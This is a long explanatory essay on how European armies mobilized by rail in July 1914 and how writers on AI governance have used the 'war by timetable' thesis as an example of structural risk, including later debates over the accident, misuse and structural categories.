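# The railway mobilization schedules of July 1914 as an example of structural risk from AI

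## How armies mobilized by rail, and what happened between 23 July and 4 August 1914

In the summer of 1914, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew within two weeks into a war among the great powers of Europe. The continental powers had prepared for such a war by planning how to call up their reservists and carry them to the frontier by train, and their staff officers had turned these plans into railway timetables. According to one account, the timetables pushed leaders who did not want a general war into one. Since 2019, some writers on artificial intelligence have used this account as an example of structural risk, meaning harm from a technology that works as intended but changes the incentives of those who use it or compete over it. Historians disagree about the account. Much of their disagreement is factual and concerns how a mobilization worked, how much of it anyone could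 stop or alter, and the order of events from 23 July to 4 August.

### Why the armies went by train

A continental army was small in peacetime compared with its size in war. Each year the state conscripted young men, trained them for two or three years and sent them home, where they remained liable to recall. HistoryNet, in a popular history of military railways, gives the German standing army as 856,000 men, with 4 million reservists, and the Russian as more than 1.4 million, with 7.5 million reservists. Such an army could not fight as soon as its government decided on war. Officers first had to bring in the reservists, clothe and arm them and fit them into their regiments, then move the regiments to the frontier with their horses, guns and food.

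Troops moved much faster by rail than on foot. In 1830 a British regiment travelled 34 miles on the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days to march, according to Pratt (1915), *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest 1833-1914*. At that marching pace, a German corps (a standard large formation of about 40,000 men) would have needed roughly a month to get from Silesia, in the east, to the Belgian frontier. In 1914 the troops from Silesia spent up to four days on their trains, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, part of an online series on the German army of that year. Railway lines could also carry many more trains than before. Derrick's talk for the British National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, quotes figures from the historian Martin van Creveld showing that the record around 1870 was eight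 trains a day on a single-track line and twelve on a double-track line, and that by 1914 these numbers had risen to 40 and 60.

### From the warning to the frontier

The word "mobilization" often covers two operations. Mobilization proper meant calling up reservists and bringing units to war strength. Concentration (in German, *Aufmarsch*) meant moving those units by rail to their planned positions near the frontier. A general mobilization involved the whole army, while a partial one involved only some of its districts or corps.

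Before mobilizing, a government could take pre-mobilization measures to make mobilization faster, such as recalling troops from leave and posting guards on railway bridges. Russia had a legal name for this stage, the Period Preparatory to War. *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, an article by Major F. During that appeared in abstract in 1935, describes how Germany took quiet measures until noon on 31 July, when the government issued a warning of imminent war, and then open ones until the mobilization order at 5 p.m. on 1 August.

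That order, which German History in Documents and Images prints under the title *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, is two sentences long. The first puts the army and navy on a war footing in accordance with their mobilization plans, and the second sets 2 August as the first day of mobilization. The order could be this short because the plans counted everything from that first day, so 6 August, for example, was day five. *Mobilization-3-Planning*, from the same online series, describes how army commanders received their secret deployment orders in sealed envelopes.

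Next the reservists travelled to their depots. Individuals and small groups took ordinary trains, and larger groups took extra ones. Major During counts 700 special trains in the first two days, which officers and railwaymen arranged together while the peacetime timetable was still running. At the depots the men collected uniforms and weapons, and the units took in horses. In Austria-Hungary the infantry could march fairly soon, but the cavalry had five days to get ready and the artillery seven, according to Rauchensteiner's history of the Habsburg monarchy's war, *The First World War* (2014).

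At midnight between the second and third days, the military timetable replaced the civil one across Germany. Ordinary passenger traffic stopped, though planners had kept some local trains to supply the cities. Mobilization traffic peaked over the next three days. Staff officers had scheduled 20,800 trains over twenty days to carry 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies. *Railroads During Mobilization-4* lists among them coal trains from the Ruhr to the naval ports, trains of reservists bound for East Prussia, and trains that took civilians, cattle and valuable breeding horses out of the border areas.

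Several brigades left early for the frontier, at peacetime strength, to cover the rest of the army while it assembled, and six more gathered near Aachen for a surprise attack on Liège, the Belgian fortress in the path of the German advance. The main body began to move on the evening of day five. According to HistoryNet, German planners allowed fifteen minutes to unload a trainload of infantry, twenty for horses, and two hours for artillery. The men often had to march another 50 kilometres or more from the railhead to their assembly area, and the army could advance only from there. The French plan of 1913, Plan XVII, had the same sequence. *1914 French mobilization*, an encyclopedia article, lists its stages as mobilizing the men, concentrating them on the borders, organizing them into armies, and launching the first offensives.

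### How planners built a timetable, and why it was hard to change

Planners worked backwards from the time of arrival. *A fruitful collaboration*, a chapter on the British army's preparations, describes how the War Office sent the railway companies a list of every unit, with its strength, its starting station and the hour at which it had to reach its port. A clerk at the London and South Western Railway, which ran the port of Southampton, used each train's arrival time to calculate when it had to enter his company's lines. He gave that time to the neighbouring company, whose staff did the same, and so on back to the starting station. A change to one train disturbed others on the same lines. When the army altered the strength of its units in December 1913, the planners expected to need four months to revise the scheme, and the new version came into force on 1 April 1914.

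Germany revised its plans on the same yearly date. Twenty-six line commands, each under an army officer working with a senior railway official, made sure the General Staff's timetable would work on their stretch of the network. The planners assumed a standard train of 110 axles, about 54 wagons, travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, they chose this speed to leave room for breakdowns and delays. In the autumn of 1913 they began preparing a faster timetable, at 40 kilometres an hour, but had not finished it when war came. On double track a train could leave every twenty minutes. On single track, where returning trains needed the same rails, the interval was forty minutes.

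Once the trains were running, the schedule was hard to change. The lines were close to full, so a train that left at a new time had to take another train's place. Engines and wagons also had to be in the right places. The German concentration used 165,000 closed wagons and 60,000 open ones, and in the first four days railwaymen had to move 530 locomotives to the districts that would need them. Emptied trains went back for further loads. If the General Staff had sent an army in a new direction, much of the rolling stock would have been along the old route.

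The order of the trains mattered too. A German corps sent its advance parties first, then engineers and supply detachments, cavalry, headquarters, infantry mixed with field artillery, and finally the medium guns and service columns. A halt halfway through would have left infantry at the frontier without its heavier guns and much of its transport. The routes and destinations were also prepared for particular troops, and a corps sent elsewhere would have had none of these preparations. Medical officers had checked village wells, and planners had allowed about ten houses for each company. Small villages in the Eifel hills, near Belgium, had track layouts and unloading ramps far beyond their own needs. Stations along the way prepared food and coffee for the passing trains.

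### The German concentration in the west, in numbers

An active corps with all its columns filled about 140 trains, a reserve corps 85 and a cavalry division 31. Horses took up about half of the 6,010 wagons that an active corps needed, since a freight wagon could hold forty men but only eight horses. Most corps had 20 trains a day, because each of a corps's two divisions sent off a train every two hours for twenty hours, and the timetable left the other four hours free so that late trains could catch up. At that rate, 140 trains take a week.

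Thirteen double-track routes led west, with a combined 660 trains a day, or roughly 50 on each. Of the 34 corps that used them, 28 had to cross the Rhine, which meant about 550 trains a day over fifteen bridges. Cologne had the heaviest traffic. Between 2 and 18 August, by Major During's count, 2,150 trains went west over the city's four-track northern bridge, on average one every ten minutes, and another 60 troop trains a day used the southern bridge.

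Sources disagree about the number of trains through Cologne. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* says the same 2,150 trains had crossed by 8 August, which cannot be right, because a train every ten minutes for seven days comes to only about a thousand. HistoryNet mentions an estimate of 650 trains a day through Cologne alone, which looks like the total for the whole western front.

The fighting troops had all left their trains by 14 August, day thirteen of mobilization. The second echelon had done so by 17 August, day sixteen, and Major During records no serious mishap. Including those sent to the eastern and northern frontiers, 11,100 troop trains carried about 3,120,000 men and 860,000 horses.

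### What could still be stopped or altered

Most of the German army had not left for the frontier before the evening of 6 August. A halt before then would have kept the army at or near its depots, except for the covering troops, the force near Liège and the units that had entered Luxembourg on 2 August to seize its railways. Germany would have lost time by halting, and the loss would have grown if the neighbouring armies had kept moving.

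Smaller disturbances were easier to deal with. The daily four-hour gap absorbed delays, and HistoryNet describes "railway maneuvers" in which German staff officers had to improvise after the umpires declared a line destroyed or abruptly changed the plan. But when General Max von Hausen, who commanded the Third Army, asked for two of his corps to deploy further west than planned, the railway officials refused. The railways regained flexibility as the concentration ended. From the tenth day, railwaymen held back empty trains returning from the frontier, and by 21 August this reserve was large enough to move seven corps behind the western front.

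Austria-Hungary had to decide whether to redirect part of its army while its trains were already running. Its plans divided the army into three groups: one for Serbia, one for Russia, and a reserve, the B Echelon, that would go south against Serbia but turn north-east to Galicia, the province bordering Russia, if Russia entered the war. Rauchensteiner recounts that in April 1914 the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, reported to the Emperor that the turn should ideally come before the fifth day of mobilization and had to come before the sixteenth. The railway office of Conrad's staff doubted whether the turn could be made.

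On 30 July, news arrived that Russia was mobilizing. The railway office asked for 24 hours to work out a general mobilization that would also redirect the B Echelon, made up of the 2nd Army, from Serbia to Galicia. The head of the office, Colonel Johann Straub, then advised against redirecting most of it. He thought the railways could not cope with a sudden switch, and that the troops would reach Galicia in time even after a detour through the Balkans. Units still waiting for their trains could not go straight to Galicia either, because one regiment of a brigade might arrive in Serbia while the other went towards Russia. Conrad gave way, and on 31 July the commander of the 2nd Army learned that he was to continue towards Serbia. Rauchensteiner notes that only one corps and parts of another went directly to Galicia.

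Very little had moved by then. Thirty-one trains left for the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day, enough for about four divisions. Rauchensteiner accepts that it would not have been sensible to bring a regiment back to its barracks only to load it again, partly because of the effect on morale after crowds had seen the men off with flags and brass bands. But he is certain that the staff could have halted trains and redirected them, and he estimates that failing to do so delayed readiness against Russia by a week or more. He blames the plans, which the staff had adjusted since 1908 but never rewritten. The train counts support his case, but it is harder to judge whether the railway office could have produced a new timetable in the time available, given that British planners allowed four months for a revision in peacetime.

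### How fast each army was

HistoryNet divides the French movement under Plan XVII into eleven days for the most urgent needs, a twelve-hour pause to make up delays, and five more days, with 56 pairs of trains a day on each main double-track line. On that schedule, the French were about as fast as the Germans. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* says they were two to three days slower because French recruits travelled further to their muster stations. A gap of that size is hard to see in the opening moves, since French troops advanced into Lorraine on 14 August, the day the German fighting troops finished detraining.

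Austria-Hungary's large units were ready between the fifteenth and eighteenth days. Part of the delay came from the call-up rules, which included an "alarm" period and a 24-hour free day before reservists reported. Some men turned up early and had to camp outside barracks that were not ready for them.

Sources disagree widely on how long Russia needed to concentrate its army. *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014), in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, puts it at a month or more, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary needed. HistoryNet puts Russia only three days behind Germany. The encyclopedia's figure is more believable for the whole army, since the average Russian soldier had to travel 600 to 700 miles. But Russia could attack before all its troops had arrived, and its First Army crossed into East Prussia on 17 August. According to Rauchensteiner, Russia could also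 send 260 or more trains a day to the deployment zones, against 153 for Austria-Hungary, whose railway experts expected to fall steadily further behind from the fifteenth day.

| Army | First day of mobilization | Days to concentrate | Calendar date this implies | Source for the days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, in the west | 2 August | 13 for fighting troops, 16 for all | 14 and 17 August | During |
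| France | 2 August | about 17 | 18 August | HistoryNet |
| Austria-Hungary, against Russia | 4 August | 15 to 18 | 18 to 21 August | Rauchensteiner |
| Russia | 31 July | 30 or more | end of August or later | 1914-1918-Online |

### The crisis, day by day

The powers belonged to two blocs. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them by treaty in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France, Russia and Britain formed the opposing Triple Entente. France and Russia had agreed in a military convention to mobilize at once if any member of the Triple Alliance did. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and its officers had discussed with the French general staff how to move British troops inland from the French coast. No treaty bound Britain to fight for either country, but it had joined the other powers in 1839 in guaranteeing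 Belgium's neutrality. Serbia belonged to neither bloc and looked to Russia for support.

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, a young Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The government in Vienna held Serbia responsible, secured a promise of German support in early July, and delivered its demands to Serbia on 23 July. The table lists the steps the main belligerents took next.

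| Date | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary | Ultimatum to Serbia, with 48 hours to reply |
| 25 July | Serbia | General mobilization, followed by a reply that accepts most of the demands |
| 25 July | Austria-Hungary | Breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization against Serbia (first day 28 July) |
| 26 July | Russia | Pre-mobilization measures begin |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary | Declares war on Serbia |
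| 29 July | Russia | Partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, after the Tsar approves and then withdraws an order for general mobilization |
| 30 July | Russia | General mobilization (first day 31 July) |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary | General mobilization (first day 4 August) |
| 31 July | Germany | Warning of imminent war |
| 31 July | Germany | Ultimatum to Russia to stop its war measures within 12 hours |
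| 31 July | Germany | Ultimatum to France to say within 18 hours whether it will stay neutral |
| 31 July | Belgium | General mobilization (first day 1 August) |
| 1 August | France | General mobilization (first day 2 August) |
| 1 August | Germany | General mobilization (first day 2 August) |
| 1 August | Germany | Declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | Germany | Occupies Luxembourg and sends Belgium an ultimatum demanding passage, with 12 hours to reply |
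| 3 August | Germany | Declares war on France, after Belgium refuses passage |
| 4 August | Germany | Invades Belgium |
| 4 August | Britain | Orders the mobilization of its army and sends Germany an ultimatum over Belgium |
| 4 August | Britain | At war with Germany from 11 p.m., when the ultimatum expires |

Italy stayed neutral. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August, the day the main wave of German troop trains began leaving for the west.

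## How writers on AI risk came to use the 1914 example

By early 2019, most writers on the dangers of AI divided them into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk came from people who used AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video for political ends or building a drone that could find and blow up a target on its own. Accident risk came from AI systems that behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misread its surroundings and crashed. Writers concerned with misuse discussed whether researchers should submit sensitive work for review before publishing it. Those concerned with accidents wanted systems that engineers could understand and that would not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

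Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division missed a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Their article appeared on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They complained that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers who think this way look for remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the causes often go back much further, to the incentives a technology creates, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective to take these into account.

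### The railway passage

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the First World War, in a single paragraph. They describe "a prominent interpretation" of the war's origins, in which the interlocking schedules of the European railways required "speedy and all-or-nothing" mobilization decisions. On this interpretation, the railways were a "contributing factor" in the outbreak and scope of a war that, many argue, resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. They acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. They use the example only to show that a technology can have far-reaching bad effects while working exactly as its makers intended.

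This claim is much more cautious than the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim, which opens Derrick's talk, that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. But it still depends on facts about the schedules. If a government could have mobilized only part of its army, the decision was not all-or-nothing, and if it could have waited a few days without much disadvantage, the decision did not have to be made quickly.

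The railways are the opening illustration in the article that introduced the idea of structural risk from AI, and are its founding example only in the sense that they came first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could have deleted the paragraph about them without weakening their argument, which they go on to make with present-day cases. The summary on the Center's website, GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, leaves the railways out.

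Gavin (2017), in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, had already applied "the 1914 railroad analogy" to cyber weapons. He observes that American policymakers in a crisis tend to think of the Munich Agreement of 1938, while scholars of international relations are more likely to think of July 1914. Several standard concepts in international relations draw on the 1914 crisis, including the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe both studied international politics, which probably helps explain why they thought of 1914 too.

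Gavin examined the analogy in more detail than they did, and he trusted it less. He found that railways and computer networks both began as civilian technologies, that both help an army mainly by making its other weapons more effective, and that both leave leaders less time to decide. But a cyber attacker can hide, while everyone can see a railway and knows whose trains are on it. The attacker can also change methods during the fighting, whereas a plan that depends on railways is hard to alter once it has begun. Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit" and warns that historians have challenged the idea that sticking strictly to mobilization schedules caused the war. He attributes the war to political rivalries, though he thinks the railways shortened the time for decisions while Europe lacked institutions in which governments could consult each other quickly.

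### Two questions and a test

The first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two main questions is whether AI could change political, social or economic conditions so that even competent and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to take risks. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked. AI might help a state collect and process enough data to find another state's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. This example is the closest of all their cases to the railway story, because a government with defensive aims acts for fear of being too late.

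They see a similar danger in cyber operations. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into each other's networks early and to escalate quickly. Outside the military, they mention that AI could favour big companies, replace workers and make personal data more profitable to collect.

The second question is how existing pressures affect the way people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Within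 a country, regulators and courts can reduce such pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the problem is harder between countries, which have no authority above them.

To tell structural causes from others, they ask what would happen if one agent behaved differently. In a typical case of misuse or accident, the harm would be much less likely if the criminal had different motives or the engineer were more careful. If the causes are structural, the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

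The nuclear example passes this test fairly easily, since a calmer leader on one side would not make either side's missiles any safer. The result for the Uber crash is less clear. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own account, the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, but the pressure to cut corners would have remained and might have caused another crash later. The result therefore depends on whether "the risk" means that crash or crashes of that kind. Anyone who applies the test to July 1914 likewise has to choose between that war and wars of that kind.

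When one party cannot remove a risk by behaving better, several have to act together, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for shared norms and institutions. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which states cooperated this way for a while. They also want historians and social scientists to join the discussion, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise that no one intended.

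### Disputes over the category

Dafoe soon used the term more broadly. His June 2019 slide presentation, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, lists eight "structural sources of risk", including high uncertainty, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear near the start as reasons why AI will be hard to govern. By that list, nearly anything that makes AI hard to manage is a source of structural risk.

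Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, had noticed people using "structural risk" for different things, and proposed treating structure as a perspective on risks rather than a category of them. The Uber crash, for example, can be an accident and still have structural causes. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a particular risk depends on incentives, but not what share of the risk from AI is structural.

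They still found it useful to distinguish "AI risks with structural causes", such as the Uber crash, from "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has made missiles easier to find. The railway example is of the second kind, a non-railway risk partly caused by railways. One commenter objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe. The post's author conceded much of this and replied that the category now seemed mostly an unnecessary abstraction, and that it would be enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

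In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wanted people to stop using the accident-misuse split without caveats. He believes that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future, is structural in the way climate change is. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

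Several other AI safety researchers disagreed with Krueger about what the words imply. John Wentworth said that industrial accidents usually involve an obvious risk that someone failed to deal with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was more likely to let people off, because it blames the structure rather than any person or organization. Krueger called this a good point. It also applies to 1914, because calling the war a structural failure may seem to clear the leaders of blame before examining what they did.

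Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does things they never wanted. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. His example was a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, though neither side misused its systems and the systems did what their designers intended. Krueger doubted that even this distinction was clear, because the designers would hardly have intended everyone to die. By the end they agreed that some cases fit neither category, and disagreed mainly about what "accident" means.

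Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, returned to treating structural risks as a category and divided them by where they start. They may start in society, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested model, or in an AI system, as when social media algorithms change how people vote. He adds a third class, harmful feedback loops, because he thinks they can drive the worst outcomes. He admits that it is hard to decide which cause came first, since each can lead to the other. His scheme covers almost everything, including the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse. The third class is still useful, and it fits 1914, when one state's mobilization gave the next a reason to mobilize.

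*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes such a loop in detail. Organizations turn to AI for advice on problems so hard that they cannot easily tell when the advice is wrong. They come to trust the AI more than they should, relax their oversight and use it more, which encourages other organizations to do the same.

### What took the place of the railways

Dafoe changed examples within two years. In *AI governance* (2020), he explains structural risk with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. He finds it hard to blame any one person or group for these effects. Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels and climate change as their example, and Krueger uses climate change.

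None of them explains why it leaves out the railways. One likely reason is that the other examples need less defending, since few readers will dispute that burning fuel warms the climate. The new examples still show that harm can come without anyone intending it, but they don't show that a technology can leave leaders too little time to think. Climate change, for instance, builds up over decades and doesn't force governments to decide within hours.

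In his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe uses "structural risk" in yet another sense, applying it to races in which competitors cut corners on safety. He models a race between two powers as an auction in which both bidders pay what they bid but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Each power bids by accepting a greater risk of disaster. If both are rational and understand the game, a typical result is that each bids, on average, a third of what the prize is worth to it. Suppose a leader thinks winning would be as much better than the status quo as nuclear war would be worse. Dafoe reckons that this leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

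The exact figure means little, since in a related group of models the contestants use up half the value of the prize. The model is relevant to structural risk because neither leader in it is malicious or careless. Dafoe expects real leaders to do worse, because they may be overconfident, care about honour, or believe that their own side is being more careful than the other. Such a race could last for years. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he describes the same pressure over the long run, in which groups that gain an advantage eventually force the rest to adopt the same methods or lose resources to them.

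The chapter does mention railways, as a technology that, like electricity and computers, changed whole economies. To show how information technology can speed up a crisis, Dafoe uses the "flash crash", in which financial markets lose enormous sums within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly compares automated retaliation to a market crash, but one that ends in missile launches, and it likens competition in autonomous weapons to the Cold War nuclear arms race. Flash crashes illustrate speed, which the climate change comparison does not. An important difference from July 1914 is that people made every decision then, however little time they had, while in a flash crash machines act before people can step in.

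*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses geopolitical risk without a historical case. In its scenario, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until there is a war, which "could be triggered by any event". This is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy and leads to a similar conclusion, that the remedy lies more in relations between states than in the AI systems.

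| Text | Comparison for harm that arises from incentives or competition |
|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Railways in 1914; an avalanche |
| Dafoe, slides, 2019 | None |
| Dafoe, post, 2020 | The combustion engine |
| Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022 | Fossil fuels and climate change; an avalanche |
| Krueger, 2023 | Climate change |
| Dafoe, handbook chapter | The race for nuclear technology in 1945 |
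| Kilian, 2024 | Fossil fuels; submarine warfare in the First World War |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | The Cold War arms race; market crashes |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025 | None |

Kilian comes closest to keeping the original railway example, though he writes about how the war was fought rather than how it began. He says that all parties thought unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable until Germany began it, and he uses this to show how new capabilities and strong incentives can change what states permit themselves.

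### 1914 in debates about AI and war

Writers on strategy and military affairs have used 1914 more often, though seldom for the timetables. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* discusses a book by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. The article compares the strategic uncertainty that AI creates with the uncertainty and rival blocs that preceded the war. It attributes this account of the war's origins to historians, and says the book's theme is the fear of a repeat in the age of AI. In May 2023, Kissinger said that military confrontation between powers like the United States and China had historically been inevitable, but that nuclear weapons and AI had changed the situation (Fortune, 2023).

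The railway example appears in Country Squire Magazine's *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (2023), which takes up an article that Kissinger opened with the First World War. The response describes the industrial powers' dependence on trains to mobilize quickly as "analogous to the present dangers of AI, though in a basic way". *AI*, a Substack essay on AI experts by robertsdavidn, also retells how staff officers planned their rail movements hour by hour.

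The first book in a series on joint military operations from Marine Corps University in the United States, published in 2026, covers the period before the war. According to the publisher's summary, statesmen and generals of that time faced far larger and faster changes than in any earlier age. The series introduction links that period to the present, where AI is among the technologies to be studied. Marine Corps University writes that the vocabulary may be new but "the problems are not".

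Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew a lesson from 1914 that conflicts with the railway story. Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks* (2020) reports that he was thinking of cavalrymen with lances who charged machine guns because their commanders had not understood how industry had changed war. Groen feared that officers who still plan with slide presentations and radio calls would be as helpless against an enemy using AI, and he wanted the American military to adopt AI soon so that it could act faster than its opponents. If every major military did the same, each would have less time to respond to the others, which is the kind of pressure that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

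## First view: the timetables imposed the war

The timetable thesis is that rigid mobilization plans and railway schedules imposed war on leaders in 1914. It is also called "war by timetable", after *War by time-table* (1969), a short book by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. He had been making similar arguments since the 1950s. According to RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011), his *Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) already tended to portray the outbreak of war as an automatic process, largely out of politicians' hands. His famous sentence about the railway timetables appeared in his 1963 illustrated history of the war. World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* quotes it from the 1963 book, though advertisements for the 1969 book also use it.

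### Taylor's argument

Taylor believed that no government had set out to start a general war. Statesmen made threats, as they had in earlier crises, and expected them to work again. His explanation of why they led to war this time has five steps:

1. Every continental power planned for speed. Each had a vast conscript army and feared that its rivals would be ready first.
2. Nobody could improvise a mobilization. The plans depended on trains that staff officers had timed to the minute months or years ahead, so a government in a crisis could only use the plan it had.
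3. Each mobilization forced the next, because a power that waited would face an enemy that was ready when it was not.
4. The German plan turned mobilization into invasion. The General Staff did not expect a decisive victory if it had to fight France and Russia at full strength together, so it meant to defeat France before Russia was ready.
5. Statesmen who mobilized in order to deter their rivals therefore set off a war.

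Good evidence supports the first two steps. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, gives figures from the historian David Stevenson of 10,000 trains for the French mobilization and 1,000 for the British, and nobody could have scheduled that many trains in a few days of crisis. But some plans were slightly flexible. Ham also writes that Plan XVII allowed Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, to shift each corps's unloading point forwards, backwards or sideways. That is a much smaller change than choosing a different enemy, the kind of change that matters most to Taylor's argument.

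The third step works best for Russia and Germany. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about what the mobilizations contributed to the war, the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains why Germany could not just watch Russia mobilize. Germany's plan depended on mobilizing faster than Russia, so that it could at first leave few troops in the east and send most of its army against France. If Russia got far enough ahead, Germany would have to divide its army between the two fronts and give up hope of a quick victory in the west. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned in a memorandum that Germany's military situation was getting worse from day to day.

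The timetables explain the start of the chain less well. Austria-Hungary's first mobilization was against Serbia and did not threaten Russian territory. Russia responded because its ministers had decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war, and no railway schedule obliged them to do so. France's mobilization also followed from a political promise, made in its military convention with Russia.

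The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The French army could mobilize and wait, and on 30 July the French cabinet ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres from the border. But German troops were in Luxembourg on the first day of mobilization. A bookseller's description of Taylor's *War by Timetable* places the flaw in the great powers' war plans, especially Germany's. If that is right, "war by timetable" is a slightly misleading name, because France and Russia also had detailed timetables that did not require them to invade anyone at once.

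The fifth step requires that leaders at least partly misunderstood their own armies. Ham's account of how governments made their plans gives some reason to think they did. In Germany, the Kaiser and the army chiefs had excluded parliament and the War Ministry from war planning in 1889, leaving it to the General Staff. Only Britain had a committee in which politicians and commanders regularly discussed war planning. A minister who did not know what the army would do on its first day could easily mistake mobilization for a threat that he could later withdraw. Ham himself, however, says the leaders planned a war that they knew would engulf Europe.

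Events at the end of July fit Taylor's account better than anything earlier in the crisis. According to Trachtenberg, German leaders had thought Russia was bluffing. On 29 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. On 31 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, promised to support any reasonable German proposal and to have nothing more to do with the consequences if France and Russia rejected it. But Russia had already ordered general mobilization, and the news probably reached Berlin before Grey drafted his telegram. Trachtenberg largely accepts the argument that Russia's order cut short talks that would normally have led to an agreement, though he adds that the danger of war had made governments willing to talk.

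### The book and its evidence

*War by Time-Table* was a book for general readers, with 128 pages and many pictures. It grew out of a theme that Taylor was developing in lectures. John Roberts, the general editor of the series, also edited a history of the twentieth century published in instalments, for which Taylor wrote an essay on the same theme. A book of this kind has little room for references, so readers had to take much of it on trust.

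Taylor's main evidence was the content of the plans and the order in which governments acted on them. Historians broadly agree about the order. His claim that nobody wanted a general war is harder to support because it rests on a lack of evidence to the contrary. In the 1963 book he says that the details of the crisis show no "conscious determination to provoke a war" and no sign of the profound forces that people expect behind a great event. By 1969 the German historian Fritz Fischer had studied German documents and concluded that Germany bore the main responsibility.

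Another objection is that leaders did not cite the timetables when they made their decisions. In a passage from *The Marne, 1914* reproduced in the blog post *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), Holger Herwig writes that no government referred even in passing to an inexorable timetable that required war. He is arguing against Henry Kissinger, who had written of a "military doomsday machine" that drove Europe's leaders to war. If the schedules had left leaders no choice, some of them would probably have mentioned it at the time. Their silence does not prove that the timetables had no influence, since ministers may have felt hurried without knowing exactly why.

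Taylor liked explanations of this kind. "Men are reluctant to believe that great events have small causes", he wrote in 1963, and he thought this had led them to invent deep causes for the war once it had begun. He had already annoyed many historians with *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), which gave accident and blunder a large part in causing that war too. He titled a 1977 essay in *The Journal of Modern History* "Accident Prone, or What Happened Next".

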